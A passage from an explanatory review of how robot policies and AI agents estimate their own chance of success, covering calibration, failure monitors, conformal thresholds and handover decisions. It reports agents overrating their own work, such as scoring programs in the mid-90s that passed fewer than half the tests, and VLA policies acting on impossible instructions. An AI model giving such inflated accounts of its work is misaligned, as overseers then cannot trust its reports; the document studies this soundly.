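In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that succeeded in about 78% of runs. Before a run started, raw token probabilities had a calibration error of 21.2 points and a Brier score of 0.222. A prompt ensemble followed by Platt scaling cut the error to 3.6 points and the Brier score to 0.170. A constant forecast of 78% would also score about 0.17, so the method had mostly learned the average success rate. The method also took 713 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 65 for the raw probabilities.

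Neither method works on π0.5, which has no action tokens, so Huang and colleagues built one that uses the policy's internal representation of the scene. They gave each moment in the successful demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s and trained a small network to predict the list from the representation. Because the lists are random, the network's best prediction for a group of n similar moments is the average of their lists, and the squared entries of that average have an expected value of 1/n. Large outputs therefore mean that the demonstrations contain few similar moments. Platt scaling then turns this measure of unfamiliarity into a probability of success. On OpenVLA-OFT, the method's Brier score before the run started was 0.161, a small improvement over a constant forecast, and it took no longer than reading the token probabilities.

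Calibration aside, raw token probabilities are poor at separating successes from failures. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested five simple summaries of these probabilities partway through runs of OpenVLA, UniVLA and π0-FAST, and found AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.63. A network trained on recorded outcomes to predict success from the same probabilities reached 0.57 to 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data, so the probabilities do contain information about success.

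Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, used outcomes to retrain OpenVLA itself to assign higher probabilities to its actions in successful runs than in failed ones. The AUROC on long LIBERO tasks, also measured during the run, rose from 0.45 to 0.74, but the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A simple predictor trained on the original policy's internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.64, and the test was too small to show that retraining was better. The simple predictor also leaves the policy unchanged, so the warehouse's 200 test runs still apply.

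### Coding agents that estimate their own success

The study of coding agents by Kaddour and colleagues, published in February 2026, covered 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs to real software. For each task, one agent wrote a fix and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. An agent making an estimate before the fix was written could read the task and the code but couldn't run or change anything. An agent making one afterward could also see the proposed fix. In a variant of the later estimate, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs first.

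| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before (AUROC) | Average estimate after (AUROC) | After looking for bugs (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini's estimates before the work were so close to 100% that they hardly differed from task to task. GPT and Claude did somewhat better, but with only 100 tasks, the 95% ranges for their AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so either could be close to chance.

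For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards. The differences are well within chance, but it is surprising that seeing the fix didn't help. In one case, an agent gave a change to a web browser a 45% chance of success because it would require knowing the exact name of a setting. The reviewing agent saw a plausible-looking fix and gave it 82%, but the fix failed.

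Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. The estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so stopping runs when confidence dropped would have ended many that would have succeeded.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) had found the same overconfidence in earlier models. On 1,140 short programming tasks, every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, but Claude models improved from one version to the next.

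They also tested how the estimates affect decisions. A model was offered nine contracts in turn, each paying $1 if it solved a task and costing $1 if it failed. It had a 50% chance of being able to solve each task, so accepting every contract would break even on average. A perfect forecaster would accept only the solvable ones and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After seeing its earlier results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half and made a profit. Its AUROC didn't improve, but its estimates already contained some information, so becoming more cautious was enough. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates after the same kind of feedback and earned almost nothing.

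### Newer agents

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three newer models to estimate their chances of success on computer tasks from the task description alone, then measured their success rates over 32 attempts per task. GLM-5.2, a large model, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The two small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

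GLM-5.2's overestimate of 13 points is much smaller than the 35 to 77 points in Kaddour and colleagues' study, but the tasks were easier. GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time on the first set, so it could have overestimated by at most 27 points, and it overestimated by about half that. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 also overestimated by about half the maximum possible for them. GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 was slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have had from always predicting a 73% chance of success.

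In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from scratch and then score their own work. The true score was the share of hidden tests the new program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. The later GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. The agents were judging finished work rather than forecasting success, but the results show that not every model is overconfident, so a correction fitted to one model could make the next one's estimates worse.

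As with predictors trained on earlier runs, a high AUROC may reflect only which tasks are hard. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small agents on simulated household chores. Their confidence in the first few steps separated tasks with an AUROC of about 0.83. But when the researchers compared runs of the same task, the AUROC at the start was 0.53 for one agent and 0.40 for the other.

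### Inside information and shared errors

The main argument for introspective confidence is that a system has information about itself that no outside predictor can observe. The warehouse manager can use a light meter to check whether the aisle is dim, but the meter can't detect that the policy assigns similar probabilities to two ways of gripping the bin. The results of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues support this argument, since token probabilities helped predict success once a network had learned to interpret them.

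The main argument against relying on a policy's own confidence estimate is that the flaw that causes a failure can also corrupt the estimate. If the policy mistakes a shadow for the edge of a bin, it may choose the wrong grip with high confidence, because that grip would be right if the shadow were an edge. This mistake can't affect a light meter's reading, which doesn't depend on how the policy interprets the image.

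Using several models doesn't necessarily remove such errors, because the models can agree and still be wrong. Before the work began, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study agreed on whether a fix would succeed for 87% of tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Suvarna and colleagues compare self-assessment and outside assessment more directly. Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task 32 times, and then several models, including Qwen3.5-9B itself, tried to pick a successful attempt from the records. On the easier set of tasks, Qwen3.5-9B picked a successful attempt 54.2% of the time and GLM-5.2, a stronger model, did so 64.6% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a random pick. Any inside knowledge Qwen3.5-9B had therefore helped less than GLM-5.2's greater ability. The models were judging finished attempts, and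 the results could differ for predictions made before a run.

A stated probability may draw on little information from inside the model. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), researchers altered parts of the reasoning that a vision-language model had written before its answer. In about 64–73% of cases, the model's stated confidence in what it had seen barely changed. Training the model to be better calibrated did not tie its confidence more closely to its reasoning, since the figure for that version was higher, at 70–79%.

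I think the second argument is stronger for raw confidence scores, but it doesn't rule out using them as one input to a predictor trained on outcomes. The warehouse could record the policy's confidence at the start of each test run and check whether it improves predictions based on light level. The natural place to check is the 40 dim runs, where a useful score should be higher in the 31 successes than in the 9 failures. With only 9 failures, the AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.1, so the test could detect only a fairly strong signal.

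## Checking whether a predictor can be believed

The warehouse could base its forecasts on the light level, records of past runs or the policy's own confidence. Whichever it picks, it should test the predictor on runs that weren't used to build it. What the test can show depends on how those runs are chosen.

### Holding back whole tasks and conditions

Testing a predictor on a random sample of held-back runs shows how well it does on more runs of the same kind. To find out how well it would do in a new aisle or with a new type of bin, the developers have to keep all the runs from one aisle or with one bin type out of the training data, then test the predictor on those.

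In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) compared failure detection on familiar and unfamiliar tasks using a real robot arm. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. A version of the SAFE detector scored 99.2% on cube-handling tasks that appeared in its training data and 79.7% on tasks kept out of it. The researchers chose every setting, for their own detector and the ones they compared it with, using only the familiar tasks.

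Predictors should also be scored within each task, because they can score well overall just by telling hard tasks from easy ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* examined software-agent runs and found that more than 99.93% of the success-failure pairs used to compute the overall AUROC compared runs from different tasks or models. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task scored up to 0.945 overall but exactly 0.500 within tasks. Monitors that used the early part of a run scored 0.50–0.55 within tasks. Another predictor that the paper cites scored 0.841 overall using only properties of the task, even on unfamiliar software tasks.

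### Fixed settings, intervals and trivial rivals

If developers try ten thresholds on the test runs and report the best result, part of that result is luck. The developers of FIPER, the monitor presented in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, chose its threshold type and smoothing window by comparing scores on the test runs. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) chose these settings on one half of the runs and scored the other half. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, but a score that gives more credit for early alarms fell by 0.040 on average, and by 0.153 on a rope-folding task.

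Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, guarded against this by designing their monitor on one set of simulated tasks, locking its settings and opening the results of five test sets once each. Their time-stamped records show one lapse, in which they filed the plan for one robot policy about two hours after opening its result. Their main comparison passed the test they had set in advance, with a p-value of 0.026. But the p-value doesn't show the size of the improvement in AUROC, and its 95% interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.063, so the true gain could be close to zero.

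Intervals matter even more for the warehouse arm, which failed only 12 times in 200 runs. If the developers hold back half of the failures and the predictor catches all 6, the 95% lower bound on its long-run catch rate is only 61%. If it catches 54 of 60 held-back failures, the 95% range is roughly 80% to 96%. At the arm's failure rate, collecting 60 failures takes about 1,000 runs.

Developers should report calibration as well as discrimination, and compare the predictor's scores with those of trivial baselines, such as a constant forecast of 94%, the average success rate for each task, or a light meter's reading. Li, Fan and colleagues also tested how much a camera adds to a monitor that already has the elapsed time and the robot's positions and actions. In 1,248 new simulated runs, the camera raised the AUROC by 0.0035, less than the 0.02 they had set beforehand as the smallest useful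 gain.

### When run length gives the answer away

Elapsed time is a surprisingly strong baseline for predicting failure. In most tests, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. Failed runs are therefore longer, which gives a monitor more time to raise an alarm.

Li, Tan and colleagues (October 2026) showed this problem in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, a study of reworded instructions. Developers usually train and test a VLA on the same ten LIBERO instructions, word for word. When the researchers reworded them, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 85.6% to 47.6%. The 95% range for this drop was 31 to 45 percentage points when they resampled single runs, but 22 to 53 when they resampled whole tasks, which allows for differences between tasks.

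They tried to recover the loss by asking the policy for an action under four wordings, including the original, and carrying out the action closest to the other three. The policy then succeeded in 68.8% of runs, or 53.2% without the original wording. Training the policy further on reworded instructions worked much better, raising success to 83.6% with new wordings and 81.6% with the originals.

Disagreement between the actions for different wordings might still warn of failure. To test this, the researchers ran OpenVLA-OFT 500 times, always carrying out the action for the original instruction, and recorded how much the actions for the other wordings differed. They also recorded three other signals for comparison, and scored each run by the highest value each signal reached.

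| Signal | AUROC, whole run | AUROC, first five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions so far | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Disagreement between wordings | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Disagreement between altered camera images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Disagreement after adding noise inside the network | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Change of plan between decisions | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Successful runs took a median of 13 decisions and failed runs 28, so the length of a run predicted failure perfectly. The other signals scored well because a signal's maximum tends to be higher over more decisions. A meaningless signal with a 2% chance of spiking at each decision would spike at least once in 23% of runs with 13 decisions and 43% of runs with 28. Over the first five decisions, which every run reached, no signal was clearly better than chance. But only 14 of the 500 runs failed, too few to rule out a real signal.

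The researchers therefore repeated the test with an extra mug on the table, and 51 of the 500 runs failed. They also used a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with how long things last. At each decision, they took only the runs still in progress and measured how well the scores up to that point separated the runs that would fail from those that would succeed. These runs had all lasted equally long, so length couldn't affect the result.

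Disagreement between wordings was the only signal informative from the first decision. Its AUROC was between 0.598 and 0.620 for the first seven decisions, while the other signals stayed at chance. The other signals became informative from about the eighth decision, and by the twelfth, two had higher AUROCs than disagreement, at 0.70 to 0.79. These later figures come from only 85 to 175 runs, and the successes among them were unusually slow. The study covers one policy and one changed scene, and the researchers did not correct for testing four signals at seven decisions.

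The first decision comes before the robot moves, so this signal could be used to predict the outcome in advance, though only weakly. Over the first five decisions, a threshold that caught 80% of the failures would also have flagged 67.5% of the successes.

Li, Fan and colleagues checked how widespread the length problem is. They built a clock that uses no sensors and raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than a set number of steps. If the alarm sounds at step τ, the clock's balanced accuracy is

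½ × (share of failed runs longer than τ + share of successful runs that end by τ).

The best value over all τ is the highest score the clock can achieve using run length alone, and calculating it doesn't require building a monitor. It was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of runs. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.971, while FIPER scored 0.712. In 816 new simulated runs of another policy, changing only the rule for when a run stops raised the clock's score from 0.500 to 0.965.

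Run length did not explain all of FIPER's results. On the score that rewards early alarms, elapsed time alone never did significantly better than FIPER. Among runs still in progress a quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER beat chance on two block-handling tasks, but on the T-shaped block task it did not beat chance at any point.

Another remedy is to cut every run of a task to the length of the shortest one. Jadhav and colleagues did this, and it reduced the AUROC of elapsed time within tasks to 0.500. Without the cut, elapsed time would have flagged every failure in one set of tasks, along with about 10% of successes. The cut falls at a different point for each task, so length can still reveal which task the robot is doing. When Li, Fan and colleagues pooled the tasks in SAFE's data after such a cut, elapsed time still had an AUROC of 0.587.

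A predictor that outputs one number before the run cannot benefit from the run's length, so comparing it with a monitor scored on whole runs would make it look worse than it is.

### What an alarm is worth when failures are rare

Suppose the warehouse finds a predictor that catches 90% of failures and gives false alarms in 10% of successes, and uses it for 1,000 runs. At a 94% success rate, 940 runs would succeed and 60 would fail. The predictor flags 54 of the failures and 94 of the successes, so only 36% of its 148 flags are right. Of the 852 runs it clears, 846 (99.3%) succeed.

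The same predictor looks very different at other success rates.

| Success rate without the predictor | Runs flagged per 1,000 | Flags that are right | Success rate of cleared runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.5% (the arm in dim light) | 280 | 72% | 96.9% |
| 94% (the arm overall) | 148 | 36% | 99.3% |
| 99% | 108 | 8% | 99.9% |

As a policy improves, a larger share of the predictor's alarms are false, even if the predictor is as good as before. AUROC and balanced accuracy don't show this, because neither depends on how common failures are. Plain accuracy would rank a predictor that is right about 900 of 1,000 runs below one that always predicts success and is right about 940.

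This calculation makes published results look less impressive. With its best-scoring type of threshold, FIPER caught 91% of failures and falsely flagged 35% of successful runs, averaged over its test tasks. At those rates, it would flag about 384 of the warehouse's 1,000 runs, and only 14% of those flags would be correct.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

A predictor also needs a threshold above which its score counts as an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from the scores of past successful runs and keeps the rate of false alarms below a chosen level. It works for any score and any distribution of scores.

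Suppose higher scores mean more risk, and the warehouse will accept false alarms in 5% of the runs that would succeed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n = 50 successful runs that played no part in training the predictor, and record their scores.
2. Multiply n + 1 by 1 minus the error rate and round up. Here 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49.
3. Sort the 50 scores from smallest to largest and take the 49th as the threshold.
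4. Flag a new run if its score is above the threshold.

The proof requires the 50 old scores and the score of a new successful run to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 51 scores is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 51st. It is above the 49th smallest old score only if it ranks 50th or 51st. The probability of this is 2/51, or 3.9%, which is within the 5% limit. Ties can only lower this probability. With the 48th smallest old score as the threshold, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is too high.

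This is why the calculation uses n + 1. Taking 95% of 50 and rounding up would give the 48th score. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction, so it describes its error level as approximate.

The rule also determines the minimum number of calibration runs. If the threshold is the highest score among n earlier successful runs, a new successful run exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1), so a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 19 successful runs and a 10% limit at least 9. Jadhav and colleagues had only five calibration runs per task on real robots, too few for a 10% limit, so they reported no false-alarm rate there.

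A monitor that produces many scores during a run also needs its threshold to be set using each run's highest score. If it instead had a separate threshold at each of 20 moments, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the moments were independent, 64% of successful runs would set off at least one alarm. FIPER's best-scoring threshold is set separately for each moment, and its developers acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover it. They also trained part of the monitor on the runs they used to set the thresholds, although the proof strictly requires separate runs.

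### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not limit missed failures. Random scores would satisfy it and catch about 4% of failures. A similar calculation using the scores of failed runs can limit misses. If the warehouse flagged every run that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring of its 12 failures, it would miss a new failure with probability 1/13, or 7.7%. But one failure with an unusually low score could lower the threshold so far that most successful runs would be flagged too.

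The 3.9% is also an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the warehouse might have collected. The warehouse has only one set, and if its scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low. There is a 28% chance that the threshold gives false alarms in more than 5% of successful runs in the long run, and a 3% chance that it does so in more than 10%.

The limit also applies only to the overall false-alarm rate, so the rate in a single condition can exceed it. Dim runs make up 16.5% of the arm's successes. If all the false alarms happened in dim light, the predictor could flag 24% of the successful dim runs and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 3.9%. The warehouse could set a separate threshold for dim light, since that takes only 19 successful dim runs and it has 31.

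Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new score no longer comes from the same source as the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changed environments, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors as everyday causes. Li, Tan and colleagues set a threshold on one group of LIBERO tasks and applied it to another group, where the wordings typically disagreed about twice as much. The scores exceeded the threshold at 39% of decisions, compared with a target of 10%.

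Acting on the score can have a similar effect. In another test, the researchers made the robot replan more often when the wordings disagreed. It then made more of its decisions in situations that produced high scores. As a result, 33.3% of decisions had scores above a threshold that only 10% were expected to exceed, compared with 15.6% on the normal schedule.

A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that if no event's probability changes by more than ρ, the error limit rises by at most ρ. Suppose the warehouse moves the arm to a work shift in which half the runs are in dim light. Dim runs then make up 44.1% of successes instead of 16.5%, so ρ is 27.6 percentage points and the 5% limit becomes 32.6%. This limit allows for the worst case. If all the false alarms happen in dim light, as in the example above, the actual false-alarm rate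 would rise from 3.9% to about 10%.

The threshold can also be adjusted as new results arrive. Jadhav and colleagues aimed for false alarms in 10% of successes. Their program raised the threshold by 0.045 after each false alarm and lowered it by 0.005 after each success without one, so the changes cancel out when one success in ten sets off an alarm. In simulation, this kept the overall false-alarm rate between 8% and 9%, but the rate reached 19–37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. Moving the threshold can't repair a predictor that has stopped ranking runs correctly, because it doesn't change the ranking. On recorded runs of real robots, a monitor that never updated had an AUROC of 0.62 on its original task and 0.54 after a switch to a new task or policy version.

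## Deciding whether to run, hand over or refuse

A conformal threshold limits how often a predictor raises false alarms, but somebody still has to choose the limit, and a sensible choice depends on what failures cost. Suppose a safe success by the warehouse arm is worth 1 and a failure costs 20. Having a person move the bin is worth 0.4, because the bin arrives but the person's time costs 0.6. If the arm succeeds with probability p, the average value of sending it is

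p − 20(1 − p) = 21p − 20.

A run is worth more than 0.4 when p is above 20.4/21, or about 97.1%. In bright light, the arm's measured rate is 98.1% and a run is worth 0.61, so the manager should send the arm. In dim light, the rate is 77.5% and a run is worth −3.7, so a person should go.

A manager who knew only the overall success rate of 94% would value a run at −0.26 and give every bin to a person, which is worth 0.4 per bin. With a light meter, the manager can use the arm in bright light and a person in dim light, which raises the average to 0.57. The meter therefore adds about 0.17 per bin.

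If a success is worth 1, a failure is worth −L and the best alternative is worth A, running the policy is the better choice when its probability of success is above (A + L)/(1 + L). Refusing the job leaves the bin on the shelf and is worth 0 here. Handing the job over is worth more, so refusing is the best alternative only when nobody is free to take it.

| Cost of a failure | Threshold if a person is free | Threshold if nobody is free |
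|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 83.3% |
| 20 | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.0% |

The warehouse's 90% standard would suit a failure cost of 5, so it is too lenient if failures really cost 20.

Using a single cost also hides differences between failures. Suppose a safe failure costs 2 and an unsafe one costs 110. The arm's 10 safe failures and 2 unsafe ones then cost 20 on average. But if both unsafe failures happened in bright light, where the arm failed three times, the average failure there would cost 74. The threshold for bright light would then be 99.2%, and the arm would no longer meet it.

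### Whether the evidence is strong enough

The 98.1% success rate comes from 157 successes in 160 runs, and its 95% lower bound is 95.2%. At that lower rate, a run would be worth about zero, so the tests don't yet show with 95% confidence that the arm should replace a person, even in bright light. The decision for dim light is much more certain, because a policy right at the threshold would fail 9 or more times in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tests of 40 runs.

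Another 109 bright runs without a failure would raise the lower bound above 97.1%, but an arm with a true success rate of 98.1% has only a 13% chance of doing this. If failures continue at the present rate, the developers will need about 650 more runs, with at most 12 failures. A fresh test would be safer, because adding runs to a finished test gives the arm a second chance to pass by luck. The fresh test would need 104 runs without a failure.

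The expected-value rule doesn't require 95% confidence. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rate in bright light is 158/162, or 97.5%, which is just above the threshold. There is about a 68% probability that the true rate is above the threshold. A manager who cares only about the average value of the next run should send the arm.

Releasing the arm for thousands of bins is different because a mistake would repeat. If the true success rate is 95.2%, each bright run is worth 0.4 less than having a person do the job. If it is 98.1%, each bin given to a person during further testing loses 0.2. Over thousands of bins these losses add up, so a few hundred more test runs seem worthwhile.

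### Safer runs, but fewer of them

Running a policy only when its estimated chance of success is high enough is called selective operation. Its two basic measures are coverage, the share of jobs the policy attempts, and risk, the failure rate among those attempts. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) chooses the uncertainty threshold with the lowest expected penalty on a set of test cases. When the penalty for an error was small compared with the penalty for handing over, the best rule accepted every prediction, even those with the maximum uncertainty score of 1.0. When the error penalty was 20 times the handover penalty, the best threshold was 0.236, so the robot handed over many more decisions. For the warehouse arm, the ratio is 35, because the penalty relative to a success is 21 for a failure and 0.6 for handing over.

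The table compares several rules for the arm. The "better predictor" is the hypothetical one that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes.

| Rule | Coverage | Failure rate of attempts | Average value per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send a person | 0% | none attempted | 0.40 |
| Always send the arm | 100% | 6.0% | −0.26 |
| Send the arm in bright light | 80% | 1.9% | 0.57 |
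| Send the arm if the better predictor clears it | 85.2% | 0.7% | 0.79 |
| Send the arm if a perfect forecast clears it | 94% | 0% | 0.96 |

A robot can achieve a high success rate on the runs it attempts by handing over everything difficult. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends tracking both the robot's success rate and how often it stops or asks for help. It also recommends reporting the detector and the calibration data, because the results depend heavily on where researchers set the threshold.

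The cost formula in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* uses a fixed cost for each handover and leaves out failures by whoever takes over. If the warehouse's staff failed with 1% of bins, at the same cost per failure, a handover would be worth 0.19 instead of 0.4 and the arm's threshold would fall to 96.1%. The cost of a handover could also rise during a busy shift, when one person may have several bins waiting.

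### Why cleared runs disappoint

When developers choose the situations with the highest estimated success rates, they tend to choose ones whose rates are overestimated. Suppose the warehouse has ten aisles and the arm's true success rate is 96% in each, below the 97.1% threshold. The developers test it 50 times per aisle and clear every aisle where it succeeds at least 49 times. On average, four aisles pass by luck. Their measured success rates average 98.6%, so the manager expects about 1.4 failures per 100 runs, but the arm fails 4 times per 100 on average.

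The same bias arises when developers pick the best-scoring copy of a policy, and a fresh test of the cleared aisles would reveal it. The developers could also pull each aisle's estimate towards the average for all ten, or require the lower bound to clear the threshold. With 50 runs per aisle, no aisle could pass that last rule, because even 50 successes give a lower bound of only 94.2%.

The same thing happens when a noisy predictor clears individual runs, unless its estimates are calibrated.

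### When the instruction is the problem

Sometimes the robot should refuse because the instruction makes no sense or is dangerous. Current policies are bad at this. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, two versions of a vision-language-action (VLA) model called GR00T received impossible instructions and held still in none of 400 runs. One version completed one of the scene's ordinary tasks in 61% of runs, and the other did so in 73%. Something outside the policy has to decide when to refuse.

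*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proposes a gate for robots that use a language model to interpret instructions. The gate estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then executes it, asks a question or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected penalty. The penalty for an unsafe instruction is 20 for executing it and 2 for asking about it. For a clear instruction, the penalty is 1 for asking and 4 for refusing.

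Suppose an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe. The expected penalty is 20(1 − p) for executing it, p + 2(1 − p) for asking about it, and 4p for refusing it. The robot minimizes this penalty by executing when p is above 18/19 (94.7%), refusing when p is below 40%, and asking in between. If the operator changes the penalties, the thresholds change with them without retuning. These probabilities concern only the instruction, so a warehouse would still need an estimate of whether the arm can move the bin.

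Derner fitted the gate on household instructions and tested its decisions in text, without a physical robot, using three small language models. On new household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57–0.83 for an unguarded agent and two kinds of prompt, one of which stated the penalties. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, so the 95% upper bound on its rate of executing unsafe instructions is 2.1%. In two new robot settings, its penalty was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher. It needs eleven model outputs per decision, compared with one for a direct prompt.

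With two of the six model configurations, a simpler gate based only on a vote among ten sampled answers never let the robot execute a clear instruction. The votes were often unanimous, so many instructions received the same estimate. If that estimate was below the threshold, the robot executed none of them. CATWAY avoided this problem by combining the vote with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

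### Learning how much supervision to use

A manager can also send the arm with someone watching. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe robots that learn how much human involvement each situation needs. Their robots have four levels of autonomy:

- no autonomy, where a person performs the action
- verified autonomy, where the robot asks for approval before acting
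- supervised autonomy, where the robot acts while a person watches and can override it
- unsupervised autonomy, where nobody is involved

The robot learns how likely the person is to approve, reject or override each action in each situation. It then plans with the autonomy levels that have the lowest expected cost, including the cost of the person's help. Basich and colleagues define the robot's competence in a situation as the level it would choose if it knew the person's responses perfectly.

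The idea also works with a success probability, p. Suppose supervising the warehouse arm reduces the value of each run by 0.2, and the supervisor turns nine failures in ten into harmless stops worth 0. A supervised run is worth p − 2(1 − p) − 0.2, or 3p − 2.2.

| Estimated success rate | Person moves the bin | Arm with a supervisor | Arm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.5% (dim light) | 0.40 | 0.13 | −3.7 |
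| 95.2% (lower bound in bright light) | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 98.1% (measured in bright light) | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

In bright light, running the arm under supervision is the best option even if its success rate is at the lower bound, so the warehouse could start using it that way while collecting more evidence. Running it unsupervised would be better only if its success rate were above about 98.9%. These figures depend on the supervisor catching failures in time.

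A robot that chooses its own level of autonomy could try a dangerous level to learn from it. Basich and colleagues therefore require the robot to get a person's permission before it tries a level outside its current limits. They suggest stricter limits where failures have serious consequences, partly because early tests can make a system look more competent than it is.

In *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, Basich (2020) simulated a delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. On its first trip along a fixed route, the robot asked for approval before 45.8% of its actions. By trip 150, it performed 87.5% of actions unsupervised and left the other 12.5% to a person. Learning this took about 275 human responses, or about 375 when the destinations varied. A simulated car that had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle learned the right level of autonomy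 for almost 90% of situations from fewer than 60 responses. Basich also reports an initial test on a real vehicle prototype.

The robot learns what the person will allow, which may differ from what it can safely do. A supervisor who rarely intervenes, whether from trust or inattention, could teach it that it needs no supervision. The method also assumes that the person responds consistently. If a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell them apart, correct feedback will look random to it. Basich suggests using apparently random feedback to find features missing from the robot's model. He also suggests that when the robot is changed, the affected situations return to a more cautious level.

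In later work, robots also learn when to ask for help. In offline simulations of a robot exploring an area, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) found that a learned rule led to more exploration than a fixed threshold or a score-based rule. In closely matched situations, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more after human intervention than when it continued alone.

### What people do with a forecast

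A robot's forecast is useful only if people make better decisions with it. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) and its companion paper, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, describe an online study of whether they do. Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both under the same experiment, so they are not independent evidence.

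The 155 participants guided a simulated robot across a mostly hidden grid. They could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort. Debris could knock the robot off course when it drove itself, and a crater ended the task. Each participant saw a statement such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal" in some tasks but not others. These statements came from simulations of the task for some participants, while the researchers chose them at random for others. Some participants had a robot that drove well, and others had one that ignored its plan half the time and moved at random instead.

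Participants had significantly fewer failures with the simulation-based forecasts than with no forecast, but they also aborted more tasks when they saw a forecast. The effect size (Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1) was 0.22, compared with 0.35 for giving people a better robot. The statistical test seems to have treated 904 tasks as independent, although each participant did about eight, so the reported p-value is probably somewhat too low.

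Participants also steered more when the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence, and let it do more of the driving when it reported higher confidence. They tended to do this even when the robot's forecasts were random, so a warehouse manager might follow a poor predictor as readily as a good one.

The evidence on trust is mixed. The abstract of *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* reports increased trust, but in the companion paper the increases from accurate forecasts were small and not statistically significant (p = 0.06 for trust in the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability). Good driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation. More trust isn't necessarily the right goal, since an accurate forecast of failure should make people rely on the robot less.

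The game also had much lower stakes than a warehouse. Participants ended with 5 bonus points if an automatic run succeeded, 2 if they aborted and none if the run failed, so letting the robot drive was better than aborting if its chance of success was above 40%. The study doesn't show whether people can use forecasts well when the threshold is 97.1%, and its five verbal grades would be too coarse for a threshold that high. If the warehouse arm used the simple index 2p − 1, it would report "good" confidence in dim light, where the manager shouldn't send it.

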